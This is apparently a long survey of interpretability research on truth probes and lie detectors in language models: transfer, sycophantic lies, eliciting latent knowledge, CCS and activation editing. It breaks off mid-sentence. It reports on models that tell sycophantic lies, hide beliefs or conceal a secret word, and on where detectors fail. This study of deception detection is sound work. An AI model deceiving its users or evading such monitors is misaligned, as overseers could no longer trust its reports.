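Most truth-probe studies give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with this added text were almost at right angles to those found with bare statements, and at some layers a probe trained on bare statements lost much of its accuracy when the text was added.

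The instruction improved transfer in other respects. A probe trained on two-operation sums worked poorly on the statements about cities without the instruction, but with it the average AUROC on single, negated and paired facts was 0.96. An unrelated opening sentence of the same length also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. The word may cause the model to begin computing a reply at the last token, in which case the probe might be detecting the coming "yes" or "no".

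*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests probes on statements that follow an affirmed or negated premise. Poulis and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a premise can change the probe's output.

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer across wider differences in subject matter. They built datasets of definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, so a probe could be trained on statements like "A triangle has three sides" and tested on statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, and they transferred well among all five types. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

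The same probes failed on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular option. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's, and as honest if the expert agreed with the original answer and the model kept it. Probes trained on the five types of truth separated the lies from the honest answers with an AUROC of about 0.55.

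Another dataset put expectations and facts in conflict by using the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". False statements therefore did what the user asked, and Ying and colleagues labeled true ones as lies. Probes trained on the five types again scored about 0.55. Under these labels, a probe would score 0 if it perfectly tracked factual truth and 1 if it perfectly tracked compliance with the user, so these probes tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five types, which is below chance. This makes sense because its training labels counted false statements as honest.

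In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in lie detectors from earlier studies. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the character.

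### Transfer in larger models

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that probes fail on negated statements mainly because of the language models, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on negations of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
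|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. An AUROC of 0.55, which Ying and colleagues treat as near-total failure, would meet it.

On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and to trivia questions. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. When the same model had random weights, the AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation between true and false statements came from training the model.

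Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones, so it was useful but far from a reliable test of truth.

Their comparison of models also doesn't separate the effect of capability from the effect of layer. They chose the layer where true and false statements separate most clearly, which was layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat version, Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong at that layer, so small differences between topics could decide which topics pass. A weak result for Llama-2-7B might likewise come from using a layer where t_P is still stronger than t_G.

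Training after the initial stage can also change the result. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares versions of the same models using d′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements in units of their spread. It is negative when false statements score higher on average than true ones. For a probe trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones, d′ rose from −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 to +0.69 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. In Apertus, it rose from −1.43 to +3.05.

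Later training instead made sycophantic lies harder to detect. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four types of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.62 in the chat version. More capable models do not solve the problem in general either. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But every detector that used activations did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

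### Optimistic and sceptical readings

| Evidence | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Middle layers and larger models have a direction that works with and without "not" | A probe can look perfect on affirmative statements and reverse on negated ones |
| New subjects and forms | Probes transfer across five types of truth and to question answering | They fail once a statement requires counting three cities |
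| Lies | Probes trained on simple facts caught 94% of role-play statements correctly | They are near chance on sycophantic lies |
| Training on everything | One probe can work on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets | That probe may combine several unrelated directions |

Most of these results are compatible because they come from different tests. Ying and colleagues' logic statements include "99 < 100", which needs far less computation than a sum with three operations. Their main model is also nearly nine times as large as the one Poulis and colleagues studied most closely. The choice of layer explains much of the disagreement about negation. Probes pass on single facts and fail on counting because the tasks differ, and changing the prompt can change the truth direction even if the statement stays the same. No study varied all of these factors together, so it is unclear how much each one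 contributes.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers compare directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, treats every dimension of activation space equally, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a cosine of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes have the same weight on the first dimension, which accounts for most of the variation in their outputs. Across Ying and colleagues' datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the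 variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The near right angles that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts may therefore overstate the change, although their transfer tests show that part of it is real.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

A probe that fails on a new kind of statement does not show that the model lacks a general truth direction. In the Lima example, the direction (1, 0) was present, but the affirmative training data did not favor it over (1, 2). *Represented but misread* found a real case in base models, where a probe trained on simple statements got the negated ones backwards, yet other probes decoded the truth of every negated statement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also reports truth probes that fail while the truth remains linearly decodable, and recommends test cases for which the properties a probe might have learned predict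 different labels.

Ying and colleagues make the same argument using a single probe trained on all their datasets together. It did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies and the inverted expectations, so some direction works for all of them. They propose that activations contain truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

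However, a probe trained jointly on several kinds of statement can succeed even if the model has no shared representation of truth. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones, and 0 for all other statements, and the second number follows the same pattern for statements about fiction. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both kinds correctly by adding two numbers that are separate in the model. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones, partly because pushing activations along the general direction did not make the model's answers more accurate.

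Testing a jointly trained probe on a kind of statement left out of its training distinguishes these possibilities better. In the example, a probe trained on geography and fiction would fail on ethics if ethics had a separate, third number. The direction Bürger and colleagues trained on English affirmative and negated statements passed such a test, since it also separated true from false statements that were in German or joined by "and" or "or". In Ying and colleagues' experiments, no probe trained only on the five types of truth passed such a test on sycophantic lies.

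## Does a probe show what the model knows or what people believe?

For a statement such as "Lima is in Peru", four properties coincide. The statement is true, people believe it, texts usually assert it, and a language model would agree with it if asked. A probe trained on such statements could detect any of the four and score equally well. On other statements the properties come apart:

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Usually asserted in text | Model's answer |
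|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lima is in Japan | No | No | No | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes, by many people abroad | No | No |
| Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street | No, because he never existed | No | Yes | Yes |
| The earth is flat (said to a model playing a flat-earther) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Volvo's bus division makes the B58 | Yes | Few people have a view | Rarely mentioned | No |

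The last column gives typical answers, except that the answer for the B58 comes from the test of Gemma-2-9B described below. A probe that detected popular belief would classify the statement about Sydney as true, but most datasets for truth probes contain only statements like the first two.

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred from definitions and facts to fiction, which gives one hint about what such probes detect. No statement about what Frodo did is literally true, so the probes must detect something broader than literal truth, such as truth within a story or what texts assert.

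### Reporting facts or predicting the labeller

The same problem arises when labels come from a person who makes mistakes. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect security flaws in programs, using a reviewer's verdicts as labels. Let y(x) be 1 if program x has a flaw and h(x) be 1 if the reviewer would report one. Training looks for the probe f with the lowest total loss on C, the programs that the reviewer can check:

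min over f of Σ_{x∈C} loss(f(x), h(x))

If the reviewer catches every flaw in short programs, then h(x) = y(x) throughout C, so a probe that detects flaws and a probe that predicts the reviewer's judgment fit the labels equally well. They differ on a long program with a flaw that the reviewer would miss, where y(x) = 1 and h(x) = 0. More labels on short programs would not distinguish the two probes, because their outputs match on all of those programs.

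Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. A language model could well support both a probe for what it knows and a probe for what people believe, since predicting what people write includes predicting their mistakes. To study the problem, researchers need cases where they know the truth and can leave it out of the probe's training data.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

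Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such cases by fine-tuning models to give wrong answers in one context. They took eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. If the prompt contained the name Alice, the copy learned to answer correctly. If it contained Bob, the copy learned to follow a plausible but wrong rule. For example, when the question is whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, Bob's answer depends on whether it lies in the eastern one:

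| City | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | No | No |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer is correct, and tested them on prompts with Bob. If a probe had learned to predict the model's answer, its predictions would follow Bob's rule on Bob's prompts. As in Garg's U, they measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each probe recovered, but they used AUROC as the score. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method was a logistic probe that received two activations per question, one with each possible answer added to the prompt. It recovered 89% of the gap.

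In the hardest test, which also changed the difficulty of the questions, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, such as those about large cities or small sums, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It therefore recovered about 76% of the gap between floor and ceiling (0.26 / 0.34), or 75% with the unrounded scores. This shows that a probe trained on questions whose answers people can easily check can still work when the questions are harder and the model's answers are wrong.

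In middle layers the probes usually kept predicting the correct answer, but in later layers some switched to predicting the model's output. Both kinds of probe do well on Alice's prompts, so researchers can't tell from accuracy there which kind they have trained. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that reached 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best AUROC were 0.9, they would take the first layer with at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88.

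These models make the task easier in one respect, because each copy must still answer correctly for Alice, and training it to do so favors computing the right answer before applying Bob's rule. A model that had learned a misconception from its training text might never compute the right answer. How the model is fine-tuned also matters somewhat, since the best method's share fell from 0.76 to 0.69 when Mallen and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small added set.

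The experiment separates truth from the model's answer more clearly than it separates truth from human belief. The correct labels for cities and authors come from records that people compiled, so a probe that detected well-informed opinion would also score well. Arithmetic is a better test, because few people have a belief about a particular large sum and few texts state it. On the arithmetic datasets, the best method recovered 81% of the gap for addition, 88% for multiplication and 49% for subtraction.

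### Searching for truth without labels

Another way to avoid copying a labeller's mistakes is to use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The method turns each statement into a contrast pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes" and "Cats are mammals. No", and trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Only one of them can be true, so training minimises

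L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25. The final score for the statement is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, or 0.85 in the first case.

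A probe could reach a loss of zero by checking whether the text ends in "Yes". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this is the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that CCS removes it before training. The method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with zero loss would still have zero loss if every answer were reversed. Researchers need at least a few labels to decide which end is which.

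Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that arbitrary features of a question satisfy the conditions CCS imposes. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has any chosen property, such as mentioning a city, and 0 otherwise. For a probe that outputs p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q), the first term of the CCS loss is (h(q) − h(q))² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

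In their experiments, methods of this kind found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations, even if it had nothing to do with knowledge. They also expect later unsupervised methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. A possible reason, illustrated by the table of statements, is that a misconception can be just as consistent as the truth. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia also rejects the claim that it isn't.

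*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a partial fix. The method groups similar contrast pairs and normalises the activations within each group to reduce the influence of prominent but irrelevant features. This can remove the influence of a city being mentioned, but not that of a character's opinion if the opinion is as consistent as knowledge would be.

CCS had mixed results on Mallen and colleagues' models. A CCS probe trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. CCS probes seldom switched to predicting the model's output, which is an advantage over supervised probes. CCS also needs no labels, so it should be possible to train it on all the prompts, but when Mallen and colleagues did this, the share recovered fell to 15%. CCS was also more sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, varying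 the phrasing of the prompts lowered the CCS probe's share from 67% to −1%, while the best supervised method only fell from 87% to 83%.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add a test of whether a CCS probe gives opposite answers to opposite statements. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, add "Yes" and "No" to both, and compute a contradiction index:

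CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the "Yes" versions score 0.92 and 0.14 and the "No" versions 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20. If the probe accepts both statements, with scores of 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.5. Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models and, as a control, replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores worsened for the models whose activations had separated the statements well, so the separation depended partly on the negation itself.

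The index can expose a probe that ignores negation, a flaw that ordinary CCS may miss, but it doesn't solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues raised. The statements in this study are stereotypes and their opposites, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A probe could separate them by truth or by social approval, and adding "not" reverses both.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't state

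If probes only detected what a model would answer, they would never be more accurate than its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. These questions have many possible answers and are hard to guess.

They define a model's knowledge of an answer through a scoring method S. For a question q with a set of correct answers A and a set of plausible wrong answers W, knowledge is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

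K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

Knowledge is external if the scoring method S uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if S can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a statistically significantly higher average K than every external method.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives three of the scores from Gemma-2-9B: the probability that the model generates the answer, the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to check it, and the score from a linear probe.

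| Answer | Correct? | Generates it | Calls it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Generation ranks three of them correctly, so K = 0.375. Checking ranks five correctly (a tie doesn't count), and the probe ranks all eight correctly. K measures only ranking. If the probe classified each answer with the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would reject all six, including the two correct ones.

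Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark the answers. The probe had a higher K than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because the model was fairly good at checking answers. Comparing the probe only with generation would have made Llama's gap look much larger.

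For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the choices raised it to 32.0%.

### Analogies and the distance between passages

In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on one kind of analogy and none on another. The first task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked passages with parallel constructions. Given one passage, the model or probe had to rank others from the same sermon by how parallel they were. The second task used short stories that illustrate proverbs, and the model or probe had to find stories with the same moral. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 if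 every true match ranks above every other candidate.

| Method | Parallel passages | Parallel stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Asking the instruction-trained version | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Asking GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Asking Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between passages alone | 0.98 | – |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the rhetorical structure but cannot use it when following instructions. Their last row supports a simpler explanation, that the probe relies on how close the passages are to each other. Parallel passages usually stand close together, and a program given only the distance between them did better than the probe. Adding the activations made no noticeable difference. The activations come from the whole sermon, so they can reflect each passage's position. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which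 removed that information.

The probe and the prompted model therefore had different information. They also ranked candidate lists of different lengths, which affects average precision. GPT-5.2 and Claude recognised the parallels without the distance, but their success is not evidence about what Llama's activations contain. The comparison is fairer for the stories because they have no positions in a common text, and there is no gap between the probe and the prompted model on them.

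### Knowledge that depends on the question format

These comparisons assume that a model has one answer to a question, which the probe can match or contradict. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested that assumption without probes in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They used published intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B to follow 230 facts through its training, and asked for each fact in six formats, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging a statement.

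If all formats draw on one store of facts, a fact should become available in all of them as soon as the model can handle the format. For a fact f and a format t, this means

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is the training step at which the model first gives f reliably in format t, and E(t) is the step at which it becomes competent in that format. Suppose the model can fill in "The capital of France is ___" from step 20 and can handle multiple-choice questions from step 40. It should then choose Paris from a list by step 40. Elhelo and colleagues could test 1,031 cases, and in 47.9% of them the model did not reliably give the fact by the predicted step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the share was 50.3%.

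Some of these failures may only reflect differences in difficulty, since a person can also recognise an answer without being able to produce it. Facts that the model first gave in a format that requires producing the answer appeared on time in 40 to 90% of cases in most other formats, compared with only 3 to 42% for facts it first gave by choosing or judging. Elhelo and colleagues also attribute this gap to difficulty.

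They also searched four other models for small sets of components, with each set supporting one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the set for a country's official language lowered accuracy by 29 to 89% in the chosen format, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. The search selected for sets with exactly this effect, so this result shows that such sets exist, but not that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each format. The sets could instead be separate routes to a shared copy.

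A truth probe trained on statements most closely matches a task in which the model judges statements. If the probe's result conflicts with the model's answer to an open question, the cause may be the change of format rather than a difference between the model's activations and its output.

### Hidden knowledge, a poor route or a well-taught probe

A probe can outperform a model's answers because it learned something useful from its training labels. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so the labels cannot have supplied the tested facts. Knowing whom one person married, for example, doesn't reveal whom another did. But a probe can also learn from labels what correct answers tend to look like.

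The correct answers in the training data exactly matched the names in the database, while the wrong ones came from sampling with a setting that makes unusual answers more common. A probe could have learned to give standard, complete names higher scores. This would help explain why it scored "Volvo Buses", the database's own answer, almost six times as high as "Volvo". The same bias could inflate the result for answers that the model never generated, because those answers also came from the database.

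*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that the concern is realistic. When models generate their own answers, a baseline that uses only ten features of the visible answer text matches or beats probes on the activations. The study also includes a task that rules out such clues. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model receives a claim about where it ends up. The same positions appear in true and false claims, so a classifier given only the claim scores 0.50, which is chance.

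For long paths, the model's own output scores separated true from false claims at 0.54 and a probe at 0.58, and the study concludes that the model has no hidden answer. For short paths, the output scores reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The short-path gap is better evidence of information missing from the output, because the wording cannot explain it.

Even a real gap may arise simply because the model has learned a fact but can't reliably retrieve it when answering. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates learning from retrieval by training two models on the same new facts, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Before this training, one model had seen other facts only as statements, while the other had also seen them in forms such as "Capital of A: B". Both models could complete the original sentence for nearly every new fact, so a failure to complete "Capital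 of X:" would be a failure of retrieval. The study concludes that a model can learn a fact without learning to retrieve it in another form.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about much larger models. It distinguishes facts a model has not encoded from facts it has encoded but cannot recall, and attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. The strongest models it tested failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts when answering directly, but 11 to 12% when they could reason first.

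Reasoning improves answers even to single-step questions, such as who wrote a book, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, report that reasoning produces correct answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. One reason is that writing down related facts first helps the model recall the answer, although false ones make a false answer more likely. Elhelo and colleagues found that reasoning also restored much of the accuracy lost when they switched off the components for one format. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't fully use this ability by default, and that further training can improve it.

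These results limit what Gekhman and colleagues' comparison can show. They define knowledge as hidden only if no external method finds it. But they tried only three, none of which let the model reason before answering. If reasoning or a different question format produced the same answers, the knowledge would be hard to retrieve but not hidden by their definition.

Researchers can create a clearer case by deciding in advance what a model should conceal. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it with two methods, one that translates activations from middle layers into words and another that splits activations into separate features. Neither method needs labelled examples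 of the secret, so the word could not have come from labels. But questioning the model also worked, so the secret could be found without examining activations.

The secret word and the ant's path also separate knowledge from human belief better than questions about spouses or capitals. People have no beliefs about where an invented ant stops, and the training data is unlikely to mention it. For questions from a database, the correct label is something people wrote down. When the probe ranks Volvo above BMW, its ranking differs from the model's usual answer but still matches the human record.

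## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Gemma-2-9B usually answered that BMW makes the B58, although a probe on its activations ranked the correct answer, Volvo, higher. If the activations contained that answer, the model was not using it. A probe's score doesn't show whether a model uses a fact, so researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes as it should if the model uses the fact.

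### Information that nothing reads

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the third is +1 for sentences in the past tense and −1 for sentences in the present. If every later layer multiplies the third number by zero, a probe can still read the tense perfectly, but the tense has no effect on the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks keep information that their task doesn't require. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them choose an answer. For comparison, networks of the same design were trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, then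 probed all the networks on sentences in which these properties varied.

The table gives probe accuracies for a network that reads each sentence forwards and backwards and averages its activations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

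Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting embeddings, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but varying tense in training again made almost no difference to it.

Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task with strings of letters, in which one string "follows" from another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information, so spare capacity may be one reason probes can decode irrelevant information.

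These networks were older designs than transformers, and the experiments show only what information the task required. A network trained on a task that doesn't require tense could still give different answers when the tense changes. Testing whether it does requires editing the activations.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from a model's activations and measure how much worse the model becomes at its own task. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

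h′ = h − (w·h)w = (I − wwᵀ)h

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score on h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every activation now gets a score of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them.

Another probe might still read the property from a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore use iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes what that probe finds, and repeats until a linear probe is at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For a property with several labels, each probe has a weight matrix W, and the projection P that removes what the probe finds satisfies WPh = 0 for every activation h.

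They applied the method to BERT's last layer and had the model predict each word of a text. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy, random directions |
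|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Word class (45 classes) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Word class (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as a person's | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Removing information about the 12 word classes lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, so BERT uses word classes to predict words. Without them, it replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. In a second version of the test, which hid the word to be predicted, accuracy on determiners such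 as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

The result for grammatical links is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information, but removing it took out most of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. In the version with hidden words, word accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases.

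The last layer was the only one where BERT did not use the phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, removing them from the middle layers hurt BERT's predictions most. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and retain them through the last layer without using them again.

### Three kinds of edit

Removal is one of three common interventions. In each, researchers run the model up to a chosen layer, replace the activation h with an edited version h′, and let the remaining layers continue from there. With w again scaled to length 1, the edits are:

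| Edit | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h′ = h − (w·h)w | Whether the output gets worse without this direction |
| Addition (steering) | h′ = h + αw | Whether pushing along this direction changes the output as predicted |
| Swapping (patching) | h′ = h + (w·(h_A − h))w | Whether giving one input the value from another also gives it the other's answer |

Suppose w = (1, 0) is a truth direction, a true statement has the activation h_A = (3, 2), and a false one has h = (−1, 5). Removing the component of h along w gives (0, 5), which is neither true nor false along w. Adding 4w to h gives (3, 5). Swapping in the component of h_A along w also gives (3, 5), but the true statement's activation determines the size of that change, whereas with addition the researcher chooses the multiplier α, here 4. If α is too large, the activation may be unlike any that the model normally produces.

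Researchers can also swap the whole activation, which gives (3, 2). In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this with Mamba-130M, a small pretrained language model, after training it to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Jiang ran the model on two strings and copied an activation at one layer from the first run into the second. This closed 97.5% of the gap between the two runs' output scores, so the activation nearly determines the answer. But copying the whole activation doesn't show which part of it matters.

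### Changing one disc in Othello

The Othello experiments use addition, and they can check the result against the rules of the game. Li and colleagues illustrate their edit by changing the disc on E6 from white to black. A game of two moves is enough to show what should happen. Black opens with D6 and white replies with E6, which leaves this position with black to move:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
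| **D** | empty | black | black | black | empty |
| **E** | empty | white | white | white | empty |
| **F** | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty |

Black can play F3, F4, F5, F6 or F7. F7 is legal only because it traps the white disc on E6 between F7 and D5. If E6 becomes black, F7 is no longer legal, and E3 becomes legal because it traps E4 and E5 between E3 and E6. The other four moves remain legal. A model that uses its record of the board should stop predicting F7 and start predicting E3, even though the list of moves it received is still "D6, E6".

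Li and colleagues had only a nonlinear probe that worked, and such a probe does not provide a single direction to add. They instead adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe reported the edited board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

L is the probe's loss. The rule is like the one for training a probe, but it changes the activation instead of the probe's weights. They edited only the last token's activation, at every layer from a chosen one onwards. If they had edited only one layer, later layers would have brought back information about the old board from the unedited tokens.

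With the mine/theirs labels, Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the linear probe's direction for the new state of the square. In the example, black is about to move, so the white disc on E6 is "theirs" and p is the direction for "mine" on E6. Adding the direction for "empty" also erased discs.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves N on the edited board, took the model's N most likely moves, and added the illegal moves among them to the legal moves missing from them. In the example N is 5. A model that kept predicting the original five moves would make two errors, by including F7 and leaving out E3. The averages over 1,000 test positions were:

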